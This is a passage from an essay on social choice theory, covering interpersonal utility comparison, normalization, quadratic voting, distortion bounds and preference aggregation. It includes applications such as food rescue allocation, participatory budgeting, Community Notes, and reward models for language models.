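Lack of information protects elections from manipulation much better than computational difficulty does, as the Pierce County example shows, though this protection is weakest in small groups. Some theorists hoped that computational difficulty would prevent manipulation, since finding a profitable lie is also NP-hard under some rules, including instant runoff. But this result assumes that the number of candidates can grow without limit. With three candidates, a manipulator who knows the other votes has only six complete rankings to try. Even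 with many candidates, a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most others, and a manipulator who can't find a useful lie can simply vote honestly.

### What these elections leave out

The political elections in Todd and Volić's collections average only five to seven candidates. Parties, primaries and the cost of campaigning have already removed most of the people who might have run, which may eliminate some cycles before anyone casts a ballot. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) also suggests that the number of candidates matters. It splits the ballots of 25 American city elections into halves and checks whether a rule ranks the candidates the same way on each half. In 21 of the elections at least one rule did, though not always the same one. The elections in which no rule came close had many candidates.

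Choosing a representative also differs from deciding how to spend money. Suppose three people divide £100 by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible for herself. Whatever the division, at least one person has some money, and the other two can vote to take it and split it between themselves. Every division loses to some other division, so there is never a Condorcet winner. People usually care about more than their own share, but evidence from mayoral elections can't show how often a parliament faces choices like this, which especially interested Riker.

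The ballots are also incomplete. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner finished with less than half of all the votes cast, because many voters had ranked neither finalist. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections whose rules prevented voters from ranking every candidate, and in 38 of the other 110. In one San Francisco election, the winner finished with 24.3 per cent. Complete rankings might have revealed more or fewer cycles.

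The three American studies overlap heavily. Most of their ballots come from an archive kept by FairVote, an organisation that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate samples would be. Voters also cast each ballot under a particular rule, and some might have ranked the candidates differently if they had known that the Borda count would decide.

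Researchers could get better evidence from councils, committees and parliaments by asking members to rank every proposal in private, including those that never reached a vote, and comparing the rankings with the votes members later cast. The rankings would show how often majority preferences form a cycle, and the comparison would show how often members misreport their preferences. To find out how much misreporting depends on the rule, researchers would have to assign different rules at random to similar committees.

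## Whether strength of preference can be compared between people

Nearly every public election has a Condorcet winner, but electing that candidate may still be a mistake if the voters in the majority hardly cared about the result. Judging this requires comparing how strongly different people feel. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that such comparisons are not scientific. He accepted that economists can observe which of two things a person prefers, but he denied that any observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

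The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons raised this difficulty before Robbins did, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote at the start of *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but that if it were more susceptible in the same ratio "in all directions", nobody could ever discover the difference. The person's choices would be the same either way, just as doubling all of someone's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged.

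Robbins did not conclude that governments should stop making such comparisons. In 1938 he retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected the utilitarian idea of counting everyone's happiness equally, saying that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but saw no way to prove him wrong scientifically. Mises Wire, an online economics magazine, quotes his conclusion that the case for assuming equality is "more ethical than scientific", but that economists should still make such assumptions and work out their consequences. He took a similar view of national income, which is also calculated using conventions that do not come from science.

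### Imagining another person's place

Harsanyi replied to Robbins's objection in the 1955 article that contains his theorem on adding up utilities. People compare one another's feelings all the time by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Someone who gives up a seat to a stranger on crutches has judged that the stranger needs it more. Harsanyi divided the problem into two parts. The psychological part is that people differ in tastes, upbringing and the way they show their feelings, so others easily misjudge them. Better psychology could reduce these errors. The metaphysical part is that two people who are alike in every observable way might still differ in how much they feel. Harsanyi thought it unreasonable to assume such a difference without observable evidence.

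This is a good answer to Jevons's thousandfold difference. Everyone relies on the same principle when they believe that other people have feelings at all, which no observation proves either. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also appeals to common sense against the belief that every mind is inscrutable to others.

Comparing utility between people makes more sense for some meanings of "utility" than for others. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Ng (1997) argues that economists should study happiness instead of preference. If utility means happiness, there are facts about Ann and Bob to compare, even if they are hard to find out. If it is only a way of recording someone's choices, it is unclear what a comparison would be about.

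Ng has also proposed a unit for measuring happiness, the smallest difference in it that a person can notice. Suppose Ann can notice 20 steps in enjoyment between the worst coffee and the best, while Bob can notice only five. On this proposal, moving from the worst to the best is worth four times as much to Ann as to Bob. This might be right, but Ann may just be better at noticing small differences, as a trained wine taster is, without enjoying the best coffee any more than Bob does.

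Imagination is also imprecise. Nearly everyone would agree that losing a leg is worse for Ann than scratching a finger is for Bob, but few would trust themselves to say whether a new park would please Ann 10 per cent more than a new garage would please Bob.

### Three winners from the same rankings

The nine people who ranked A, B and C can show when this imprecision matters. Suppose that they score the options as follows.

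| People | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Everyone's scores run from 0 to 10, but a point may not represent the same strength of preference for each person. The totals depend on how we scale each person's scores.

| Scale | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range for everyone | 40 | 39 | 38 | A |
| Same standard deviation for everyone | 8.90 | 9.43 | 9.30 | B |
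| Same range, but double for the group of three | 40 | 54 | 68 | C |

The *standard deviation* measures how far a person's scores typically lie from that person's average. It is about 4.50 for each of the four people, 4.08 for each of the three and 4.11 for each of the two. Dividing everyone's scores by their own standard deviation shrinks the scores of the four the most, and this moves A from first place to last. The last row assumes that the three people who want C feel everything twice as strongly as the others.

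Each person's ranking is the same in every row, and so are the relative sizes of the gaps between that person's scores. By Jevons's argument, the nine people would make the same choices in all three cases.

The result is also very sensitive to the scale. If the three felt everything one fifteenth more strongly than the first row assumes, all three options would tie at 40 points, and any further increase would elect C. Nobody could judge so small a difference by imagining themselves in the place of the three. Other cases need much less precision. With the scores the nine gave earlier, when the four rated B at 9, the three would have to feel more than twice as strongly as assumed for C to overtake B.

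### Giving everyone the same range

If nobody can measure the right scale, a group can still adopt one that treats its members as equals. *Range normalization* sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, then adds up everyone's scores for each option. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed that if people have preferences over lotteries, this is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

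Dhillon and Mertens's most important change is to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives. They require only that a redundant option make no difference. An option is redundant if everyone considers it as good as the same lottery over the other options. For example, a fourth option that all nine people consider as good as a coin toss between A and C can't be anyone's new best or worst, so every scale stays the same.

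An option that is not redundant can still change the result. Suppose someone nominates D, which the other five people dislike as much as A. The four find D as far below C as C is below A. On a scale from 0 to 10, the four now give A 10, B 5.5, C 5 and D 0. A still has 40 points, but B now has 57 and C has 58. A loses because its supporters score B and C higher when there is a worse option, although D had no chance of winning and nobody feels differently about A, B or C.

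Range normalization also rewards exaggeration. With the original three options, A leads B by one point. One of the three people who like A least can raise her score for B from 5 to 7, and B then wins by 41 to 40. Her scores still run from 0 to 10, so the rule cannot detect the exaggeration.

A more basic objection is that people may have unequal amounts at stake. If a council's choice affects Ann's livelihood but only the view from Bob's window, giving both the same range makes his preference count as much as hers. A defender can reply that most people accept "one person, one vote", which has the same drawback.

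### Giving everyone the same spread

*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, 2020) argues that *variance normalization*, the method in the second row of the table, is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

For example, Ann gives one of ten options a 10 and the other nine a 0, while Bob gives five a 10 and five a 0. Their scores have the same range, but Ann's affect the comparison in only nine of the 45 possible pairs of options, while Bob's affect it in 25. The variances of their scores, which are the squares of the standard deviations, are also 9 and 25. Equalising the variances therefore makes up for Bob's influence over more of the comparisons.

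The method also encourages honesty among people who know nothing about how others will vote. Suppose a voter thinks that each point she gives an option raises its chance of winning by the same small amount. If only the range of her scores is limited, she does best to give 10 points to every option she likes more than average and 0 to the rest, as if she were filling in an approval ballot. If the spread is limited, each exaggeration leaves less weight for her other preferences, and her best report is proportional to her true utilities.

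But people often know something about how others will vote. In the second row of the table, B beats C by 9.43 to 9.30. If one of the three people who want C lowers her score for B from 5 to 0, C wins with 8.97 points to A's 8.90 and B's 8.21.

Variance normalization doesn't meet Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options either. If someone nominates an exact copy of B, everyone's standard deviation changes, because the four now have two options near the bottom of their scales, the three have two in the middle and the two have two at the top. C then wins with 10.37 points, ahead of 9.94 for B and 9.85 for A. The group could prevent this by counting B and its copy as one option when it calculates the spread, but somebody would have to decide how similar two options must be to count as copies.

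The two normalizations are different interpretations of equality, and neither measures who feels more strongly. Robbins would have said that the choice between them is an ethical one. As with any rule, a losing member has more reason to accept the choice if the group made it before anyone saw the scores.

### What ratings measure

Surveys often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Two people who feel the same may choose different numbers, which is one reason to distrust comparisons of their ratings. To measure this problem, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 people recruited online calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how people used the scale. These differences were related to demographic characteristics,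 so they may not cancel out when researchers compare the averages of large groups.

Researchers can also use the answers to correct the ratings. Suppose Ann rates two calibration items 40 and 60 out of 100, while Bob rates the same items 20 and 80. Bob seems to spread his ratings three times as widely as Ann, so a difference of 30 points in his ratings corresponds to 10 in hers. Benjamin and colleagues developed statistical methods for making these adjustments and found that the adjustments changed the results of some standard analyses.

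Using calibration items addresses part of what Harsanyi called the psychological problem. The method assumes that someone who uses extreme numbers for those items also does so when rating her own life. It also can't show whether two people who mean the same thing by a number feel equally strongly.

In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predict their behaviour. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. People who gave a low rating to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later. The relationship was nearly linear, so a one-point difference in rating went with roughly the same change in the chance of leaving across most of the scale. A single rating also predicted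 such actions better than a combined set of economic and social variables.

The ratings are unlikely to be arbitrary, since numbers chosen without any consistent method would not predict who leaves a job years later. The straight line also gives some support to treating the gaps between ratings as equal. But leaving a job also depends on savings, family and other offers, and people who feel everything twice as strongly might leave no sooner, since they would also feel the downsides of leaving twice as strongly.

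Ratings are therefore useful evidence for an official comparing how policies affect large groups, provided the difference is large, but they are a poor basis for choosing between options that score 40 points and 39. Ratings may also become less informative when they are used to decide an outcome, because people could then gain by exaggerating. The people in Kaiser and Oswald's surveys had little reason to do so.

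### Paying for votes with credits

*Quadratic voting* is meant to discourage exaggeration. Each person gets a budget of credits and can cast several votes for or against a proposal, but the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes. One vote takes one credit, two take four and ten take 100.

Suppose a town votes on a road and a library at the same time, and Ann has 100 credits and cares three times as much about the road. If every vote cost one credit, she would do best to spend all 100 on the road, and so would someone who cares only slightly more about the road than about the library. If n votes on a proposal cost n² credits instead, the first vote on the road costs one credit, the second costs three more and the tenth costs 19 more. Ann then does better to move some credits to the library, where the first few votes cost less. If each vote is equally likely to change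 the result on either proposal, she does best to buy three votes on the road for every vote on the library, such as nine and three, which cost 81 + 9 = 90 credits.

Quadratic voting limits the sum of the squares of a person's votes to her budget, and variance normalization limits scores in the same way. With equal budgets, quadratic voting can therefore show how strongly Ann feels about the road compared with the library, but not whether she feels more strongly about the road than Bob does. Bob has the same 100 credits to spend even if he doesn't care much about anything on the ballot.

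In one version of quadratic voting, people pay for votes with money. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl showed that, under certain assumptions, this version nearly always picks the option with the higher total willingness to pay when the electorate is large. But £100 means much less to a millionaire than to a cleaner, so willingness to pay measures strength of preference only among people with similar wealth.

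Most experiments have used credits. In *"I Can Show What I Really Like."* (2021), Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned online participants to a quadratic survey or an ordinary rating scale, then compared their answers with how they divided real donations. The quadratic answers matched the donations more closely, provided people had enough credits. This supports the method as a measure of what one person cares about most, which is the comparison that credits allow.

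In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2022), Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez compared majority voting with quadratic voting and with *storable votes*, which let people put extra votes on the issues they care about most. They used the answers of two samples of Californians about four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, drawing new electorates at random from each sample to simulate 10,000 sets of elections. Under both alternatives to majority voting, a minority with strong preferences sometimes defeated a majority with weak ones, and average welfare was higher. Quadratic voting raised welfare more, but it also more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose.

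These gains depend on how the researchers put different people's welfare on one scale. The elections were also simulated, so no real voters had to accept losing. A majority that lost to a minority with more votes might well ask for proof that the minority cared more, and equal budgets of credits cannot prove this.

Groups can also get more votes for their credits by cooperating. If Ann cares only about the road and Bob only about the library, each can buy ten votes for their own proposal for 100 credits. If they instead agree to buy seven votes each for both proposals, each spends 98 credits and both proposals get 14 votes. Two people who coordinate therefore have more influence than two who feel just as strongly but act separately.

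### How much rankings can lose

Collecting strengths of preference is worthwhile only if rankings alone lose something important. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss called *distortion*. A rule's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the total utility of the option the rule picks, over all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Researchers usually assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, which keeps the ratio from being infinite in trivial cases. This normalization puts different people's utilities on a common scale, so someone who rejects every comparison between people cannot say how large the loss is.

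*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Five people prefer A to B, five prefer B to A, and the rule picks A. The first five may hardly care, with a utility of about 0.5 for each option, while the other five have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. A then has a total of 2.5 and B has 7.5, so the distortion (the best option's total divided by the chosen option's total) is 3. A rule that picks B can do equally badly if the strengths are reversed. Tossing a coin gives an expected total of 5 in either case, which halves the distortion to 1.5.

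The loss can be much greater with more options. Suppose three people rank four options.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | B | C |
| 2 | B | X | C | A |
| 3 | C | X | A | B |

Suppose three voters all rank X second, and each of the other three candidates comes first once, third once and last once. X wins the Borda count with six points to four for each of the others, and beats each of them head to head by two votes to one. But if every voter has a utility of 1 for their first choice and 0 for the rest, X has a total utility of 0 and each of the others has 1. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility any candidate offers to the winner's total, so it is infinite for the Borda count and for any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner.

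Plurality does better by this measure. With *m* options, the winner gets at least 1/*m* of the first choices, and each person who ranks it first gives it a utility of at least 1/*m*. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/*m*², so the distortion is at most *m*². Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule that avoids randomness can do better than some constant multiple of *m*². Rules that use randomness can bring the worst case much closer to √*m*. One such rule picks an option uniformly at random half of the time. The rest of the time, it picks an option with probability proportional to its score, where a first place counts 1, a second place ½, a third place ⅓ and so on.

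Choosing plurality on these grounds would be a mistake. The people who cast the three ballots above may like their second choice almost as much as their first. X would then have a total of about 1.5 and every other option about 0.5, but plurality would not choose X. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, count the preference for plurality among the unnatural results of this approach. Distortion measures the worst case, and nobody has shown that real preferences are often close to it. With the equal ranges in the nine-person example, picking B instead of A loses only one point out of 40.

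### Options at a distance

The bounds are much lower if preferences depend on distance. Suppose ten people along a 10-kilometre road must choose between a clinic at one end, A, and one at the other, B. Five live at B and five live halfway. Those in the middle are equally far from both ends, so they might vote for A and make the vote a tie. If the rule then picks A, the ten people travel 75 kilometres in total, three times the 25 they would travel to B. In 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis and colleagues found a rule that never leads to more than three times the smallest possible total distance, however many options there are and wherever the options and voters are. No rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee a lower ratio.

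The same result holds for political opinions if people's dislike of a candidate is proportional to the distance between the candidate's views and their own. The rule requires only the rankings, not anyone's position. A rule that draws one ballot at random guarantees a ratio slightly below 3. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, no rule that uses chance can guarantee a ratio below 2.

These guarantees are strong because they assume a lot. Distances put everyone on the same scale, since a kilometre is the same for everyone. They also limit which tastes can occur together. As Gölz and colleagues point out, if Ann is close to both X and Y, and Bob is close to X, then Bob can't be far from Y. This is plausible for clinics but not for music, where two people may both love Bach but disagree completely about jazz. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) warns that a rule designed for distances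 may do very badly if preferences don't fit them, and looks for rules that do well in either case.

### One comparison from each person

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer and pool the results. Each person may make only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues worked out how much total utility a rule can lose when it relies on this information. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices are partly random. If X gives a person *d* more utility than Y, she chooses X with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β is a positive number that measures how consistently she chooses the better option.

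This randomness reveals something about strength of preference. If β is 5, someone with a utility difference of 0.1 chooses the better option 62 per cent of the time, while someone with a difference of 1 chooses it over 99 per cent of the time. The second difference is ten times as large as the first but moves the probability only about four times as far from one half, so strong preferences count for too little in the pool.

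Suppose that β is 5 and 20 people out of 100 have a utility of 1 for option A and 0 for everything else. The other 80 have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the other options. A's total utility is 20, and every other option's is 8. If all 100 people compare A with another option, about 20 from the first group and 30 from the second choose A, an even split. Comparisons between the other options also split evenly. The pooled answers therefore don't distinguish A from the other options, and with many options, a rule based on them will almost certainly pick one with a total of 8 instead of 20.

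In general, no rule can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. The bound falls towards 1 as β approaches 0, so the more consistently people answer, the less we can learn from the pool about how strongly they feel. Maximal lotteries achieve the bound exactly. The Borda count, which standard methods of training language models resemble, does worse. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and may grow as fast as β². Both are finite, whereas the Borda count's distortion is infinite when people always choose the option they prefer.

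### Two comparisons from each person

A second question to the same person can reveal something that no number of single answers can. Suppose that people in one town care only about spending on parks, and half want more while half want less. In another town, people are divided in the same way over libraries. A pollster has two questions:

- Should the town spend more on both parks and libraries, or less on both?
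- Should it spend more on parks and less on libraries, or the reverse?

Each question splits both towns evenly, so the towns look the same if the pollster asks each person only one. If she asks everyone both, people in the first town choose more spending on parks both times or less both times. People in the second town choose more spending on libraries both times or less both times, so each of them chooses more for parks once and less for parks once. The pollster can then tell that a new park would divide the first town and leave the second indifferent.

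*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It describes each option by a list of features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights form an arrow that points towards what the person likes. If each person answers one randomly chosen comparison, the average of the directions they choose points the same way as the average of everyone's arrows. This is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to tell how unequally people would benefit from it. Two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. So is asking each person once whether they strongly prefer one option to another, for almost any definition of "strongly".

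A group can then apply rules that depend on how utility is spread. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities, as Nash proposed, favours the first option. Halpern and colleagues add that how long people take to answer can give information about how strongly they feel.

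The finding about one comparison seems to contradict the bound that Gölz and colleagues proved, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues let the researcher ask about differences in every direction, and they give every person's arrow the same length. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, the equal lengths give everyone's utilities the same variance, which is variance normalization again. In the example with 100 people, the minority cares ten times as much as the majority, and the pooled answers don't show this difference.

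If all of a person's preferences were stronger, she would still give the same answers when asked which option she prefers. She would say more often that she strongly prefers one, but she would also do that if she used the word "strongly" more freely than other people do.

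## How fixed rules have performed in working systems

Organisations use fixed rules to share out donated food, spend city budgets, label misleading posts and train language models. Most of these rules use rankings, approvals or single comparisons, and do not measure how strongly one person feels compared with another. Their results depend heavily on where the inputs come from and on what people do with the output.

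### Predicted rankings for donated food

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and canteens with charities such as shelters and food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Dispatchers used to choose a charity for each donation by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations, often because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that the researchers built over a year with the organisation's staff, charities, volunteers and donors.

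Nobody could rank hundreds of charities for every donation, so the researchers built a model of each participant to predict that person's rankings. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of charities, described by features such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since the last donation. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, and when asked which represented them better, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the eligible charities, the Borda count combines the rankings, and a dispatcher picks from the top twelve.

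On 50 new pairs, the fitted models agreed with their owners 83 per cent of the time on average, and the written rules 78 per cent. One man kept his written rule although the fitted model predicted his answers better, because he thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. An employee found that her written rule favoured poorer areas while her fitted model favoured short journeys. She chose the fitted model because she thought it was closer to what matters in practice. The way the researchers asked people for their preferences therefore affected the input to the Borda count, as one would expect if people form their preferences partly while answering.

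The researchers weighted the votes by role. All participants but one thought that a person's role should affect her influence. On average they proposed giving 46 per cent of the votes to the staff, 24 per cent to the charities, 19 per cent to the volunteers and 11 per cent to the donors, and the researchers used these figures. With three staff members and six donors, each employee's ranking counted about eight times as much as a donor's. The rule therefore breaks May's anonymity condition, but the donors have little reason to complain, since they also ranked themselves last or joint last.

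*WeBuildAI* reports how the algorithm would have allocated 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of charities that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without longer journeys, which is a strong result for so simple a rule. The researchers accounted for opening hours and the types of food each charity accepts, but dispatchers may have known of other obstacles that weren't in the database. The simulation also didn't test whether volunteers would accept the journeys.

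Participants generally thought the algorithm was fair because so many groups had helped to build it, and several said that the Borda count was democratic or that it captured their views well. Three of them could not think of an alternative, which makes their approval less informative. One volunteer discovered that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less.

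Nearly everyone was also glad that a dispatcher makes the final choice. An employee said a computer will never know that someone at a particular charity loves peaches and bakes pies with them. The non-agentic system only produces the ranking, which the dispatcher can overrule. The participants accepted the Borda count combined with a dispatcher's judgment, and might not have accepted it on its own.

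### Priorities in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when each has a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't compatible. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) used public opinion to decide between possible swaps. Participants compared fictional patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The paper used a *Bradley–Terry model* to turn their answers into a weight for each type of patient. This model gives each option a score and assumes that the larger the gap between two scores, the more often people choose the higher-scoring option.

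The algorithm maximizes the number of transplants and uses the weights only to break ties. Suppose Ann can swap donors with Bob or with Carl, but not with both. Either swap leads to two transplants, so the algorithm picks the man with the higher weight, whether that weight is slightly higher or ten times as high.

In simulations, the order of the weights had a large effect on who received a kidney, while their exact size mattered little. The system therefore needs no precise measure of how much the public prefers one patient to another. But Carl can lose to Bob every time they compete for a kidney, even if the public prefers Bob only very slightly. The participants were not patients waiting for a kidney, so their answers are not evidence that someone in Carl's position would accept the rule.

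### Several rules on the same preferences

The food-rescue study used only the Borda count, so it cannot show how another rule would have performed. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared several rules on people's real choices about food donations, kidney patients, trolley problems and answers from language models. They estimated how much each person cared about each feature of the options, then calculated how much more that person would gain under a rule than from a random choice between the options.

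Random dictatorship, which gives nobody a reason to lie, lost 16 per cent of the highest possible total gain for kidneys, 26 per cent for language-model answers, 31 per cent for food and 42 per cent for trolley problems. In theory it could lose nearly all of the gain if a few people cared intensely about something that most people weakly opposed, but the four data sets contained no such pattern. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features should count in an option's favour and disagreed about how much each should count.

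Maximising the total gain has a different drawback. It left some of the 2,387 people who had judged language-model answers worse off than random choices would have, as did random dictatorship and the usual method of fitting one model to everybody's judgements. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also tested rules that maximise the total while guaranteeing each person a minimum. These rules gave everyone at least the chosen minimum but lowered the average gain, and a small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that reduction. People on the losing side have a better reason to accept a rule that limits their loss than one that only produces a high average.

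The totals depend on a questionable comparison between people. Someone who answers consistently gets larger estimated weights than someone who has the same tastes but often changes her answer. Adding up the gains then treats the consistent person as if she cared more. The results were also calculated from past choices, and none of the participants were subject to the rules.

### Sharing out a city budget

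In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects their city should pay for. Cities usually fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and so on until the money runs out. Suppose nine residents have £900 to spend on four projects.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle path | £300 | Six residents of the north |
| Playground | £300 | The same six |
| Bus shelter | £300 | The same six |
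| Library repairs | £300 | Three residents of the south |

Under the usual rule, the six northern residents get all three of their projects and the southern residents get nothing. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced the *method of equal shares* in 2020.

1. Each resident receives an equal share of the budget, here £100.
2. A project is affordable if its supporters have enough money left to pay for it. They split the cost equally, except that anyone who has too little pays all she has and the others cover the rest.
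3. The rule buys the affordable project that asks the least of each supporter, and repeats this until nothing affordable is left.

Each northern project would take £50 from each of its supporters, and the library repairs would take £100. The rule therefore selects two of the northern projects, with a tie-break to decide which. The six northern residents have spent all their money, so they can't pay for a third project. The three southern residents still have £100 each, which pays for the library repairs.

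Equal shares therefore protects permanent minorities, to whom Buchanan's defence of majority rule does not apply. The southern residents control a third of the money in every vote, provided they can agree on projects their share can pay for.

If the library repairs cost £400, however, their three supporters could not afford them, and £300 would remain after the first two purchases. Cities need a further rule for spending such leftovers. If that rule is to fund the next most popular project, the money would go to the third northern project, and the south would again get nothing. The method is also not strategyproof, because a resident who is sure that others will pay for a popular project can leave it off her ballot and save her money for something else.

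Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland both used equal shares in 2023. Evangelos Pournaras and colleagues studied the Aarau vote and found that the method funded more projects than the usual rule would have with the same money, and that the winning projects represented more parts of the city. The wider spread is better evidence that the method does what its designers intended. Funding more projects is not an improvement in itself, since one swimming pool may be worth more than ten benches.

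Joshua Yang and colleagues asked people to vote on projects in a fictional city. The participants judged equal shares fairer than the usual rule, and they also wanted the money to reach different districts and kinds of project. This suggests they accept the method's aim as well as its procedure. But it is easier to call a rule fair in an experiment than after losing a local project under it.

Residents can also help to design the rule. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process in which a citizens' committee first discusses which kinds of effect the projects should have. The areas it agrees on become parameters of an extended version of equal shares and influence which projects supporters can afford. The calculation is fixed once the committee has made these choices, whereas the dispatchers in Pittsburgh exercise their judgment after the algorithm has run.

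### Notes on misleading posts

On the social network X, users can write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. If X showed every note that most raters found helpful, the larger political camp could decide which posts carried a correction. Its programme, Community Notes, therefore looks for notes that people rate as helpful even though they usually disagree. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

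rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "unhelpful". The number μ is a general average, and *i*ᵤ adjusts for how generous or strict the rater is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ give the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining number, *i*ₙ, is the part of a note's appeal that does not depend on viewpoint. A program chooses all these numbers to match the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty on large values. It infers the positions from who agrees with whom, so it needs no data on anybody's politics. A note generally appears under the post if its *i*ₙ is at least 0.4.

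Suppose 900 raters have position +1 and 100 have position −1, μ is 0.5, and no rater is especially generous or strict. All 900 find a note helpful and all 100 find it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalty, 0.5 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ must equal 1 for the first group and 0.5 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ must equal 0 for the second, so *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0. The note stays hidden although 90 per cent of raters found it helpful. If all 1,000 had found it helpful, *i*ₙ would be 0.5 and the note would appear.

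The formula makes good use of the independence condition in Condorcet's jury theorem, since people who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake. But it breaks neutrality, because a note needs support from both sides to appear, so either side can keep it hidden by rating it as unhelpful.

As a result, few proposed notes are published. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 per cent had never appeared in public. Many of them may have been poor or unnecessary, but accurate notes on divisive subjects can also go unpublished, and false claims on those subjects often do the most damage.

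The notes that do appear clearly reduce reposting, but they often come late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attaching a note reduced a post's later reposts by 46 per cent, but its total reposts by only 12 per cent. These figures suggest that about three quarters of the reposts happen before the note arrives. A lower threshold would let notes appear sooner, but would also let through more notes that only one side finds helpful.

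People seem to accept the notes. In a 2024 survey experiment, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that Americans on both sides of politics trusted them more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. This seems to have been mainly because the notes gave explanations, rather than because people trusted ordinary users more as fact-checkers. The finding supports the view that people accept an outcome because of the reasons they are given for it. The formula only selects among explanations that people have written.

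### Reward models as Borda counts

Developers of language models use people's comparisons between pairs of answers to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives any answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually fit the reward model by the Bradley–Terry method, as in the kidney study. This sets the probability that people prefer X to Y at 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))), where *r* is the score. The method treats disagreement between people as random error around a single correct set of scores, but when their preferences actually differ, it works as a voting rule.

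Halpern and colleagues explain why the rule is the Borda count in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. If an answer wins more of its comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins fewer, lowering the score does. At the best fit, every answer's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, ranking answers by score also ranks them by how often they win against a random rival, which is the Borda order.

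For example, if the nine people who ranked A, B and C each compare every pair, B wins 11 of its 18 comparisons, and A and C win eight each. These totals equal their Borda points. The best fit gives A and C equal scores and B a score 0.45 higher, although five of the nine people prefer C to A.

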